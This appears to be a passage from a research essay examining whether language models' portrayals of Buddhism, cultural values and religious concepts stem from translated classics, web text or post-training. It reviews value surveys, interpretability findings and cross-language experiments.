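Religion can also come up when nobody has mentioned it. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that had been given no task. Nearly all of the 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, turned to consciousness. Most then became exchanges about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a system tends to end up in) and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way. In automated tests that gave Claude a task, sometimes a harmful one, it still reached this state within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

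Anthropic noted that Claude almost never referred to supernatural beings in these conversations but often drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions for ideas that were not religious in the usual sense. That description would also fit Suzuki's Zen or Barks's Rumi. One transcript ends with "Namaste", an everyday greeting in India that American yoga teachers say solemnly at the end of a class.

Another transcript contains the sentence "The gateless gate stands open." Nyogen Senzaki, a Japanese monk in California, and the American writer Paul Reps used the title *The Gateless Gate* for their 1934 English version of the *Wumenguan*, a Chinese collection of Zen cases. *Guan* means a frontier pass or barrier, and some later translators call the book *The Gateless Barrier*. So a translators' phrase did appear in a model's spontaneous writing. Claude may not have learned it from their book, though,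 because Reps reprinted the translation in *Zen Flesh, Zen Bones* (1957), a very popular paperback, and many other writers have borrowed the phrase.

Modern Western spirituality is therefore a good explanation of the vocabulary, but it doesn't explain why the conversations turned spiritual at all, since a web corpus contains far more about football and software. In June 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the cause was Claude's personality. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm, curious and open-minded, which makes it slightly more likely to raise spiritual subjects. When two copies talk, their replies reinforce this tendency at every turn. If each message were 5% more spiritual than the last on some imaginary scale, thirty messages would multiply the effect by more than four.

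Comparing models from different developers would be a good test of Alexander's explanation, because the models learn from much the same web but have different personalities. If two copies of another company's model ended up discussing software architecture, the explanation would look much stronger. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, can score conversations for unprompted spirituality, so outsiders can make the comparison.

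### A sutra to order

In *The Xeno Sutra*, Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025) present twelve verses that ChatGPT's o3 model wrote at a user's request in April 2025, and interpret them as one might a Buddhist scripture. The verses combine *śūnyatā*, the Buddhist idea that nothing exists independently of other things, with galaxies, algebra, the syllable *Om* and an Egyptian hieroglyph.

Shanahan, a computer scientist, had prompted the model in a way that made this striking mixture more likely than a plain Sri Lankan sermon on generosity. In a 29-turn conversation, he discussed theories of a conscious universe with the model and invited it to play "the being it wants to become". He then told it to imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha, and to bring back a sutra of "linguistic invention and alien beauty". He generated four versions and chose the one that seemed deepest.

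Shanahan and colleagues trace *Om* to Hinduism, although Tibetan Buddhists have chanted it for more than a thousand years. The hieroglyph does come from outside Buddhism, but Evans-Wentz linked Egypt to Tibet when he borrowed the title of the Egyptian *Book of the Dead* for a Tibetan text, and occult and new-age writers have continued to mix the two. Shanahan and colleagues attribute some of the sutra's other images, such as fractures, mirrors and glyphs, to such writing. They say these images recur when people discuss spiritual matters with language models because the training data must contain a great deal of it. This is plausible, but they didn't search a corpus or compare different prompts.

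The opening words, "Thus have I heard", do come from translations. They are the traditional English for the phrase that begins a Buddhist discourse. Bodhi uses them, while Sujato has "So I have heard" and Ṭhānissaro has "I have heard". But Victorian translators also wrote "Thus have I heard", and English readers now expect it at the start of a sutra, so it can't identify any one translator.

Embry (2025) avoided the problem of the elaborate prompt in *The Automatic Faith Project*, a student article from Mississippi State University, by asking five chatbots to create a religion without guidelines. ChatGPT invented the Path of Luma, whose followers awaken an "inner light" and seek enlightenment through compassion, truth and self-discovery. This resembles the religion of inner experience that Suzuki and Wilhelm offered their readers. However, one answer from each chatbot is only anecdotal evidence,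 and a company's efforts to make its chatbot inoffensive might well produce the same kind of religion.

### Asking what Buddhism is

Asking models plain questions, such as "What is Buddhism?", would show more than tests with sutras or invented religions do. If a model has inherited the modern Buddhism of the reformers and their translators, its answer should be mostly about meditation, the mind and the Four Noble Truths. It should include little about offerings, funerals, the discipline of monks and nuns, or merit, the benefit that Buddhists hope to gain for themselves and dead relatives by giving to monasteries.

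Researchers could ask each model the question 100 times in fresh conversations, as Seth and colleagues did with their simplest prompts. Two people would then sort the sentences in each answer by subject, without knowing which model wrote it. The test needs a control, such as Christianity, because short definitions of any religion tend to begin with its beliefs. If models also described Christianity through its creeds and left out baptisms and Sunday services, the imbalance would come from how encyclopedias describe religions, or from the Victorian idea that a religion consists of a founder and a scripture. The modernist picture of Buddhism would be a better explanation only if the imbalance were clearly larger for Buddhism.

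A second question would be "What do most Buddhists in Thailand do?" The results of TALES suggest that a model might answer it well, mentioning alms rounds, temple festivals and chanting for the dead. If so, the model has the information but leaves it out by default. Adding more text about Thai temples to the corpus might then change little, but a developer could probably change the default in post-training.

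Neither question would show whose version of Buddhism the model was describing, so the researchers would also need to check the wording, for example whether the model defines mindfulness as Kabat-Zinn did or mentions memory. For the OLMo models, OLMoTrace could show whether the training documents that contain the same phrases are translations, textbooks or advertisements for meditation apps.

The same design would work for other traditions. An answer about Hinduism might focus on the Gita and the Upanishads and neglect worship at home, and one about Daoism might quote the *Daodejing* without mentioning priests.

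Even a large imbalance would not prove that Western translators were responsible, because Asian reformers also taught a meditative, rational Buddhism. The imbalance would not always be a fault in the answer, either. Someone in California who asks about Buddhism may well want to learn to meditate, and an answer that began with merit and funerals would be less useful to them. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with a prompt that gives a different reason for asking, such as a friend's ordination in Bangkok, and see whether the description changes.

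## Do models' Western-leaning values come from translated classics?

A model may describe Thai temples accurately but still advise a Thai daughter as if she lived in California. Researchers have tested models for such skewed values mainly by giving them opinion surveys, and most have found a Western lean. Translated classics could have contributed to this lean, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

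### Placing a model among countries

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based a map on ten of its questions. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the goals a country should pursue and the qualities children should learn.

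A statistical method called principal component analysis combines the ten answers into two scores, with weights that capture as much as possible of the difference between countries. One score runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, family) to secular ones. Researchers put the same questions to a model, apply the same weights, and measure its distance from each country:

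*d* = √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²)

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) is the best-known study. Tao and colleagues told five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, to answer as "an average human being", and compared their answers with those of 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

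Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone who was born and lived in a particular country. This brought the three newest models closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan's results fell to 0.36. The model evidently had some information about Jordanian opinion that its default answers didn't reflect. But its distance from Finland's results rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming a country can also make a model overshoot.

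### What newer studies confirm

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), compared with the reference position of (3.35, 0.50) they took from Tao and colleagues. The formula gives a distance of 0.45, which is a fairly close replication.

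Most of those twelve models are small or old. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. An answer at the centre of the map would have been 0.40 units away on average, so the models' defaults leaned away from the middle. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Even then, every model except Gemini placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression.

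These distances can't be compared directly with Tao and colleagues' because they use a different scale. But naming the country reduced the distance by 61% to 71% for the newer models, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. Although the countries and methods also differ, newer models seem better at departing from their default.

The result depends partly on the questionnaire. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on a different set of cultural dimensions. Five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, were closest to the United States. The models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were furthest from China. But GPT-4, which Tao and colleagues had placed near Australia and New Zealand, was close to Iran and matched all six countries well except the United States.

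### Changing the order of the answers

The main criticism of these surveys is that trivial changes to a question can alter a model's answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 survey questions with four possible answers each. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the full wording of an answer instead of its number. With answers placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the step from one answer to the next. Changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

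Tone matters as well. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendly or combative instruction could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, though one small Qwen model moved by only 0.11. They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

In 42% of cases the ratio was above 1, so the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. This is a good reason not to say that one model is closer to Dutch values than another. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models lean the same way, because smaller differences between models raise the ratio. Both changes of tone also pushed the models, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values.

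One reply to the criticism is to rank the models instead of trying to measure their exact positions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 225 short dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. The models' scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the topic or the model's role changed, but their ranking stayed much more stable than chance would explain. However, they never varied the order of the options in the main test. The option that counted towards a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas they could classify, so a model that habitually chose the second option would have ranked high every time. They found no large order effect in a pilot test, but the pilot's details are missing from their records.

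Daryani and colleagues reply differently. They asked each model what percentage of the population would choose each answer, and they cite evidence that such estimates barely change when the prompt changes, with correlations above 0.96. This is reassuring about a model's estimates for Jordan or Japan, but less relevant to its own values, because an estimate of what other people think isn't the model's own opinion.

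Models may not have values in the sense the survey assumes. Didenko and colleagues describe a study of 56 models in which the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, whereas people who agreed with one usually rejected the other. Evidence that doesn't come from questionnaires is therefore especially useful. Tarek Naous and colleagues (2024) gave models Arabic sentences with a gap for a name, food or drink, and found that the models often favoured Western choices where an Arab one would fit better. The Western lean is therefore probably real, though nobody can say exactly how large it is for a given model.

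### Four possible sources

The most obvious source of models' Western-leaning values is everyday English writing. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was text in languages other than English, according to Meta's technical report (2024). Forums, newspapers and advice columns are full of opinions about abortion, authority and whether to trust strangers, many of them from Americans.

The people who write and rate example answers in post-training are another possible source of these values. Tao and colleagues suspect that human ratings caused the large shift towards secular values in GPT-3.5, the first of the five models they tested to be trained with such ratings.

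Company policy can also determine a model's answer. The World Values Survey asks whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In Ziaei (2026), *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, GPT-4o was told to play many individual respondents from eleven countries, and it answered "never" for all of them. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44. GPT-4o's answer describes Kenyan opinion poorly, but few developers would want their chatbot to give any other answer on its own behalf. Policy can also make a model refuse to answer, as Llama 3.1 8B did with the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all thirty of Nguyen and Ahmad's wordings.

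A company's nationality predicts its models' values less well than one might expect. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, found that on most issues DeepSeek-V3 predicted American and Chinese people's opinions about as well as American models did. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), however, concludes that models reflect their makers' values, and considers post-training the likelier cause because developers probably don't manipulate web text on a large scale. But web text could skew a model's values without manipulation, because it is already unbalanced.

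Translated classics, the fourth possible source, would mostly push a model in the wrong direction, toward the traditional end of the map. A model that took its values from Legge's *Analects* would respect authority, and one that took them from his *Book of Documents* would rate God as very important. The modern spiritual versions fit the Western lean better, because Barks's Rumi and Wilhelm's *I Ching* encourage readers to trust their inner selves. But neither book deals much with petitions or abortion. Translations of Confucius also can't explain why GPT-4o's values were almost as far from Ghana's as from Jordan's.

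### How large a share could the classics be?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a commercial model's corpus consists of translated classics, but a rough calculation is possible. The Harvard scans average about 246,000 tokens per volume (242 billion divided by 983,004). At that length, the fifty volumes of the *Sacred Books of the East* come to 12.3 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. One copy of the series would therefore be

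12.3 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.00008%

of the corpus, or less than one token in a million.

That is too low, because there are many other translations and many copies of them. Suppose the corpus includes 2,000 volumes of translated classics, forty times as many as in Müller's series, and the model processes each one ten times because of duplicates and deliberate repetition:

2,000 × 246,000 × 10 ≈ 4.9 billion tokens, or 0.03%

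If the textbooks, sermons and blog posts that depend on these translations add another ten times as much text, or 49 billion tokens, the total is 54 billion, about 0.36% of the corpus.

The number of volumes and both multipliers are guesses. If the total is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the share is between about 0.1% and 1%. Meta describes roughly half of its training tokens as general knowledge, which would be about 140 times as many tokens as the classics and everything based on them.

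Text that makes up a small share of the training data can still have a large influence. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, yet it can change a model's answers quickly because it trains the model directly on how to respond to people. The classics have no such advantage on survey questions. A sentence in which Confucius discusses *ren* gives a model little guidance on how justifiable divorce is, while many web pages discuss that question directly.

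An existing model, talkie, could provide a partial test. It was trained on English published before 1931, so translations from Legge's generation probably make up a larger share of its training data than of a newer model's, and the data includes no modern forums. If those translations caused the lean, talkie's answers should also be close to present-day Finland's. That would be very surprising, because hardly any English writer of the 1920s would have called homosexuality "always justifiable". Researchers would have to test the version without post-training, which could introduce modern opinions.

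### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with its post-trained version can show which stage produces the lean. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues gave American opinion surveys to OpenAI's early models. *Sometimes the Model doth preach* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models answered most like moderate to conservative people on lower incomes, while the versions trained to follow instructions answered most like liberal, highly educated people on higher incomes. On this evidence, post-training introduced much of the lean.

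In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' values changed during training. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. At each stage they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and climate change, and another model classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

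Training on example answers had a far larger effect than the preference stage, which usually changed little because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, its responses became more supportive of immigration.

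This is strong evidence that post-training can determine what a model says on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality of WildChat to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers. A developer in any country who trains on such conversations may unintentionally copy an American company's defaults.

Pretraining also shapes a model's values, however. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and use to score a chatbot's answers. When scoring one-word answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma rated "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama rated "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues found a similar difference in the base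 models, so it must have existed before the preference training. The study shows that values from pretraining can persist, but because both companies are American, it doesn't show that Western values in particular do.

Other comparisons show no consistent direction. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less willing. Shankar and colleagues compared models with people who had answered surveys on religion in Asia and found that post-training changed almost nothing. Both base and post-trained models mostly resembled married Hindu men in rural northern India. But the researchers built each profile from the most common characteristics of the closest 1,000 respondents, and most people in a survey of India are Hindu anyway.

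Ziaei instead measured how much a model's answers vary within a country. She told models to play individual respondents from twelve countries and divided the spread of their answers by the spread of real people's answers. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers varied as much as people's do.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
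| After training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After all post-training | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model treated the two groups alike, but a large gap between them appeared as soon as it was trained on example answers. After that training, the Nigerians and Indonesians it simulated agreed with one another far more than real ones do. Some of the base model's variety may have been noise, because it predicted individual answers slightly less accurately than always guessing the most common answer would have. But its overall distributions of answers were closer to the real ones than any other model's in the study, so it wasn't answering at random.

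None of these studies varied the translations in the training data, so they can't rule out a contribution from the classics. But ordinary web text and a set of example answers can account for the Western lean without the classics.

### Explaining *ren* is a different matter

Translations could still shape how a model explains *ren* or *dharma*, because the explanation depends mainly on the passages that discuss the term. Classics and the writing based on them might be only 0.36% of the whole corpus, but their share of its English passages about *ren* might be nine tenths. A few translators could then greatly influence how the model explains *ren* while having almost no effect on its answers about petitions.

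Some evidence suggests that how a model explains a culture is separate from its survey answers. In *Computational Orientalism*, Shahid (2026) scored 280 conversations about the Middle East with GPT-4 and a smaller model built in Abu Dhabi, rating seven features drawn from the critic Edward Said on a scale from 0 to 3. The features include whether people in the region appear as passive and whether an answer treats Western concepts as neutral analysis. GPT-4 averaged 1.73 overall and the other model 2.18. Both scored near the top for treating Western concepts as neutral, which a survey about God and abortion would not have measured.

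Shahid used Claude for the scoring, and no human independently checked it, so the exact figures are doubtful. The framing also may not have come from translators. In one conversation, GPT-4 described political debate in the Middle East as "restricted" and "state-controlled", which are terms from journalism and political science rather than from Quran translations.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of influence. Researchers would post-train several copies of one base model on examples that express different values, much as Bhatia and colleagues did. They would then give each copy the values survey and ask it to explain *ren*. If the survey answers changed but every copy still called *ren* "benevolence", the explanation would have a different source from the values.

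The results might be hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to favour personal autonomy could explain *ke ji*, Confucius's phrase about mastering oneself, as personal growth. That explanation would closely resemble Slingerland's "within yourself", even if the model had never been trained on his translation.

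## Does asking in another language change the answer?

Someone who asks about *ke ji* in Chinese might expect to avoid Slingerland's English phrase "within yourself." Chinese writing on the Analects includes Zhu Xi's commentary, school textbooks and newspaper columns, mostly by people who never needed an English translation. Whether a model draws on that material when asked in Chinese depends partly on how it connects what it has learned from different languages.

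### Separate knowledge or shared concepts

A model might learn about 仁 from Chinese text and about "ren" from English text, and keep the two largely apart. Changing the language of the question would then change which commentators influence the answer. Or the model might connect both words to a single concept. Because most training text is English, English writing could then shape that concept even for people who never use English.

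Researchers look for signs of this inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen, and each layer passes a list of numbers, *h*, to the next. After the last layer, the model multiplies *h* by a large table of numbers, *U*, to get a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens, a method that *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) explains, applies the same table earlier:

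scores at layer *n* = *U* × *h*ₙ

The result is a rough guide to what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues applied this method to Llama 2 models that were translating single words, for example from French to Chinese. In the middle layers the English word often scored highest, such as "flower" when the model was translating *fleur* to 花, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists this study among several that suggest English is a default inside multilingual models.

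The models may not have been translating into English, though. The logit lens converts a model's internal numbers into words, so even a concept that belonged to no language would appear as the nearest word, which will usually be English in a model trained mostly on English. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a proposal from several research groups that a model maps its input to a shared concept, works with that concept, and then maps the result to the output language.

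Patching provides better evidence for shared concepts. Researchers copy numbers from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind that changed the concept and the language independently. It also cites a finding that shared concepts depend little on the mix of languages in the training data. If they were simply English concepts, they should depend on that mix more.

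A concept shared across languages can still be closer to one language than to others. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models' internal steps on mathematics problems looked much alike in every language, and that languages with plenty of training text were closest to English. This does no harm in arithmetic, where the answer is the same in every language, but a model that merged 仁 with "benevolence" would lose the difference in meaning between them. Other languages may also influence English, since *Double Trouble* (2026) found that training on a second language left traces in a model's English concepts, though it did not examine what the model wrote.

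### Recognising a god and naming one

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) studied how 18 open models represent mythology. They took 27 roles from an index of folk motifs, such as the sun god, and recorded who fills each role in ten mythologies. They trained a simple classifier to identify which mythology a name belonged to from a model's internal numbers for the name and its role. The classifier was right 79% of the time on average, but when the models were asked in English for the names, they were right only 26% of the time.

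Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models keep the cultures apart internally but lose the distinctions when they write an answer. However, the classifier had an easier task. It tested whether a model given the name "Perun" recognised it as a Slavic god, whereas the question required the model to produce the name. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored 60%. When the models could choose from ten names, they got 67% right, so much of the gap may be the ordinary difference between recognising a name and recalling it.

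The researchers also asked each question in a living language associated with the mythology, such as Hindi for India and Arabic for Egypt. Scores were higher in English by 24 percentage points for Greek mythology and 18 for Egyptian. They were level for Indian mythology, and higher in the local language by 7 points for Chinese and 6 for Finnish. The researchers think these differences reflect which language people mostly use to write about each tradition. The Egyptian result fits this explanation, because much of modern Egyptology is in English. The Chinese and Finnish results are weaker evidence, since scores on two English wordings of the Mesopotamian questions also differed by 4 points.

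*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on questions of Islamic law first written in Arabic. All of them did worse on the originals than on English translations, although the same reasoning predicts that they should do better in Arabic.

A model can fail in Arabic because it lacks the knowledge or because it reads Arabic poorly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions and questions about local culture, both in English and in the local language, and calculated

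knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on general questions)

The scores are on a logarithmic scale that adjusts for question difficulty. For Chinese, the average difference was +0.48 on cultural questions and −0.44 on general ones, which gives a knowledge gap of 0.92. If a model had a 50% chance of correctly answering a cultural question in English, an advantage of 0.48 would raise its chance in Chinese to 62%.

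The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language, but translation could explain some of this result. The general questions were originally in English and were translated into the other languages, while Zhang and colleagues had Claude translate the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, models will do better in English on general questions and in the local language on cultural ones, even if they know the same things in both. Native speakers removed the poor translations, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

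Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on cultural questions in most of the local languages even before the adjustment. This is encouraging for someone who wants to ask about Confucius in Chinese. But the questions were all multiple-choice, and picking an answer from a list is easier than explaining a concept like *ren*.

### The language of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may do this in English whatever the language of the question. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) gave models the same tasks in 41 languages and a choice of tools, including translation. On all five public tests adapted for the study, models called the translation tool more than any other. About 99% of the characters in their reasoning were basic Latin letters and symbols, even when the question was in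 the script used for Hindi. When told to stop going through English, the models complied less than 1% of the time. The required format used English labels such as "Thought" and "Action", which may have encouraged the models to reason in English.

Reasoning in English could make it harder for a model to use what it learned in Chinese. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that models often had trouble recalling facts when they reasoned in a different language from that of the task.

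The language of a question can also affect moral judgements. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The models received each dilemma in English and in Chinese, with instructions to reason in one language or the other. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

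The table shows how far each change of language moved the percentage of cases in which a model blamed the person telling the story.

| Dilemmas | Changing the question's language | Changing the reasoning's language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
| Chinese collection | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |

The language of the reasoning therefore had about twice the effect on the overall rate. But on the Reddit dilemmas, changing the question's language and changing the reasoning's language reversed roughly equal numbers of individual verdicts for every model, and on the Chinese dilemmas, changing the question's language reversed more for four of the nine. This is probably because changing the question's language makes some verdicts harsher and others milder, so the shifts largely cancel out, while reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts milder.

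Li and colleagues also examined how much weight the models gave to concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority. The ranking of these concerns stayed much the same in all four combinations, so the models judged less harshly in Chinese without changing their priorities. They may just have deliberated less, since their reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long.

The same design would suit Analects 12.1. Researchers could ask in English and in Chinese what *ke ji* means, have the model reason in each language, and check whether the answer mentions both the old gloss "able to" and Zhu Xi's "subdue". If both appeared only when the model reasoned in Chinese, it would evidently have learned about the disagreement but left it out when reasoning in English. Users can't always choose the reasoning language, though. Li and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and neither reasoned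 in Chinese even when told to.

### What Mandarin does and Portuguese doesn't

A model might answer differently in Chinese only because it is less capable in any language other than English. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. They asked about seven subjects on which the United States and China disagree, and put each question in two opposite forms. For example, they paired the statement that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than undermine it with the reverse statement. A model that agreed with both would average out as neutral.

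Asking in Mandarin instead of English moved all 11 models' answers towards China, by an average of 0.84 on a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). Asking in Portuguese moved the answers of 8 of the 11 in that direction, and the average shift was 0.12.

Mandarin thus has its own effect, most likely from the views in Chinese-language text. This suggests that some of the opinions in models' answers are specific to a language. Portuguese is a fairly weak control, though, because it shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with English, and Georgian would be a stricter one. The result also doesn't mean that Chinese and English writing differ as much about Confucius as they do about Taiwan, on which governments and newspapers have taken sides.

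### Religion in Bengali and Sinhala

Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?*, built a dataset called BRAND from 2,417 religious norms in English and Bengali, such as "Avoid charging extra money on top of the loaned amount". In one test, five models had to say which of four religions a norm belonged to. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Religion | Correct in English | Correct in Bengali |
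|---|---|---|
| Islam | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| Hinduism | 84.6% | 72.9% |
| Christianity | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| Buddhism | 75.8% | 48.3% |

The near-perfect score for Islam partly reflects bias, because a model that always answered "Islam" would get every Islamic norm right. When Llama misidentified a Hindu norm in Bengali, it chose Islam 89% of the time. Most Bengali speakers are Muslims, so Bengali writing about religious duties is probably mostly about Islam.

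Some of the norms are common to several religions, and the models were supposed to recognise this. When Google's small Gemma 3 model wrongly assigned a shared norm to one religion, it chose Islam in 89% of cases in Bengali and Christianity in 72% of cases in English. Asking in Bengali instead of English replaced one religious majority's assumptions with another's and did not help Buddhists.

The models also made religion look stricter in English, where they usually mistook merely permitted practices for duties. Qwen 3 correctly recognised only 9% of permitted practices in English, compared with 35% in Bengali.

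ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote about 70% of BRAND's norms, so the answer key may contain the same simplified picture of Hinduism or Buddhism that the study was meant to detect. Two specialists in religion and culture checked every entry, but they would have caught false statements more easily than an unrepresentative selection of true ones.

Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models with people instead, using surveys on religion from 12 Asian countries and territories. For each question, they measured the distance between the model's probabilities for the answers and the percentages of people who chose them. Between a Gemma model and respondents in Sri Lanka, one measure of this distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell from 0.47 in English to 0.32 in Sinhala, while another, the Hellinger distance, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

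Both measures run from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers). They normally rise and fall together, so this result is hard to interpret. In Taiwan and Korea, with two other small models, the first measure improved slightly and the second did not change. Shankar and colleagues say in their results that local languages consistently helped, but in their discussion they say that the gaps sometimes grew. Their figures support at most a modest improvement.

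Another difficulty is that the questions given to the models may be worded differently from those the interviewers asked. The interviewers had questioned people in their own languages, but only English versions of the questions are public, so Shankar and colleagues paid translators to translate them back into Sinhala, Korean and the other languages.

### Bengali stories and an English yardstick

Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, reports that asking in an Indian language makes a model's stories less faithful to Indian traditions. Rathore asked Claude and Gemini for stories from the Rajasthani epic of the hero Pabuji, the classical Tamil poetry of the Sangam period, and Bengali folk tales. Each tradition had a simple English prompt, a more detailed English prompt, and one in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Each model answered every prompt three times, for a total of 54 outputs.

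Rathore measured fidelity by averaging the embeddings of 10 to 21 published passages from each tradition and calculating each output's cosine similarity to that average.

| Tradition | English prompts | Indian-language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic | 0.730 | 0.468 (Hindi) |
| Tamil poetry | 0.616 | 0.504 (Tamil) |
| Bengali folk tales | 0.665 | 0.393 (Bengali) |

All the published passages were in English, and the embedding model was trained mainly on English. A perfect Bengali folk tale could therefore score badly only because it was in Bengali. Rathore concedes that comparing texts this way "plausibly inflates" the drop, and recommends repeating the study with texts in the original languages and a multilingual embedding model.

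Translating the English stories into Bengali and scoring them again would be a quicker way to estimate the size of the problem. If their scores also fell from about 0.67 to 0.39, the language of the text would explain the whole result. Until someone does this, the table is very weak evidence about fidelity. The Indian-language averages also each cover only six stories, and Rathore ran no significance tests. Hindi was an odd choice for Pabuji, because the epic's performers sing in Rajasthani.

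The measure is doubtful even for the stories in English. The Bengali passages come from *Folk-Tales of Bengal* (1883), which Lal Behari Day, a Bengali Christian minister, wrote in English. A model that had learned Bengali tales only from Day's book would appear very faithful to the tradition, while one that had learned them from collections in Bengali might score worse.

Models may still be less accurate about India in Indian languages. Rathore notes that in the TALES study of stories set in India, models' accuracy on cultural questions fell from about 77% in English to about 60% in Indian languages.

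### Words made for translating

Even a model that answered a Japanese question entirely from Japanese text would be influenced by Western ideas about religion, because some of those ideas have been part of the Japanese language since the nineteenth century.

Until then Japanese had words for teachings, sects and rites, but no established word for the category that includes Buddhism, Christianity and Shinto. Japan needed one for its treaties with Western powers, which promised foreigners freedom of religion. Officials tried several words before *shūkyō*, an old Buddhist term for the teaching of a school, became standard. Jason Ānanda Josephson describes this history in *The Invention of Religion in Japan* (2012). Around 1900, Chinese writers adopted the same two characters, which they pronounce *zongjiao*.

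The word for "philosophy" has a similar history. Nishi Amane, a Japanese scholar who had studied in the Netherlands, coined *tetsugaku* in the nineteenth century to translate the European term, and it became *zhexue* in Chinese. For "metaphysics", Japanese scholars reused a phrase about what is "above form" from an ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes*. Modern readers who come across the phrase in the commentary may think of Aristotle.

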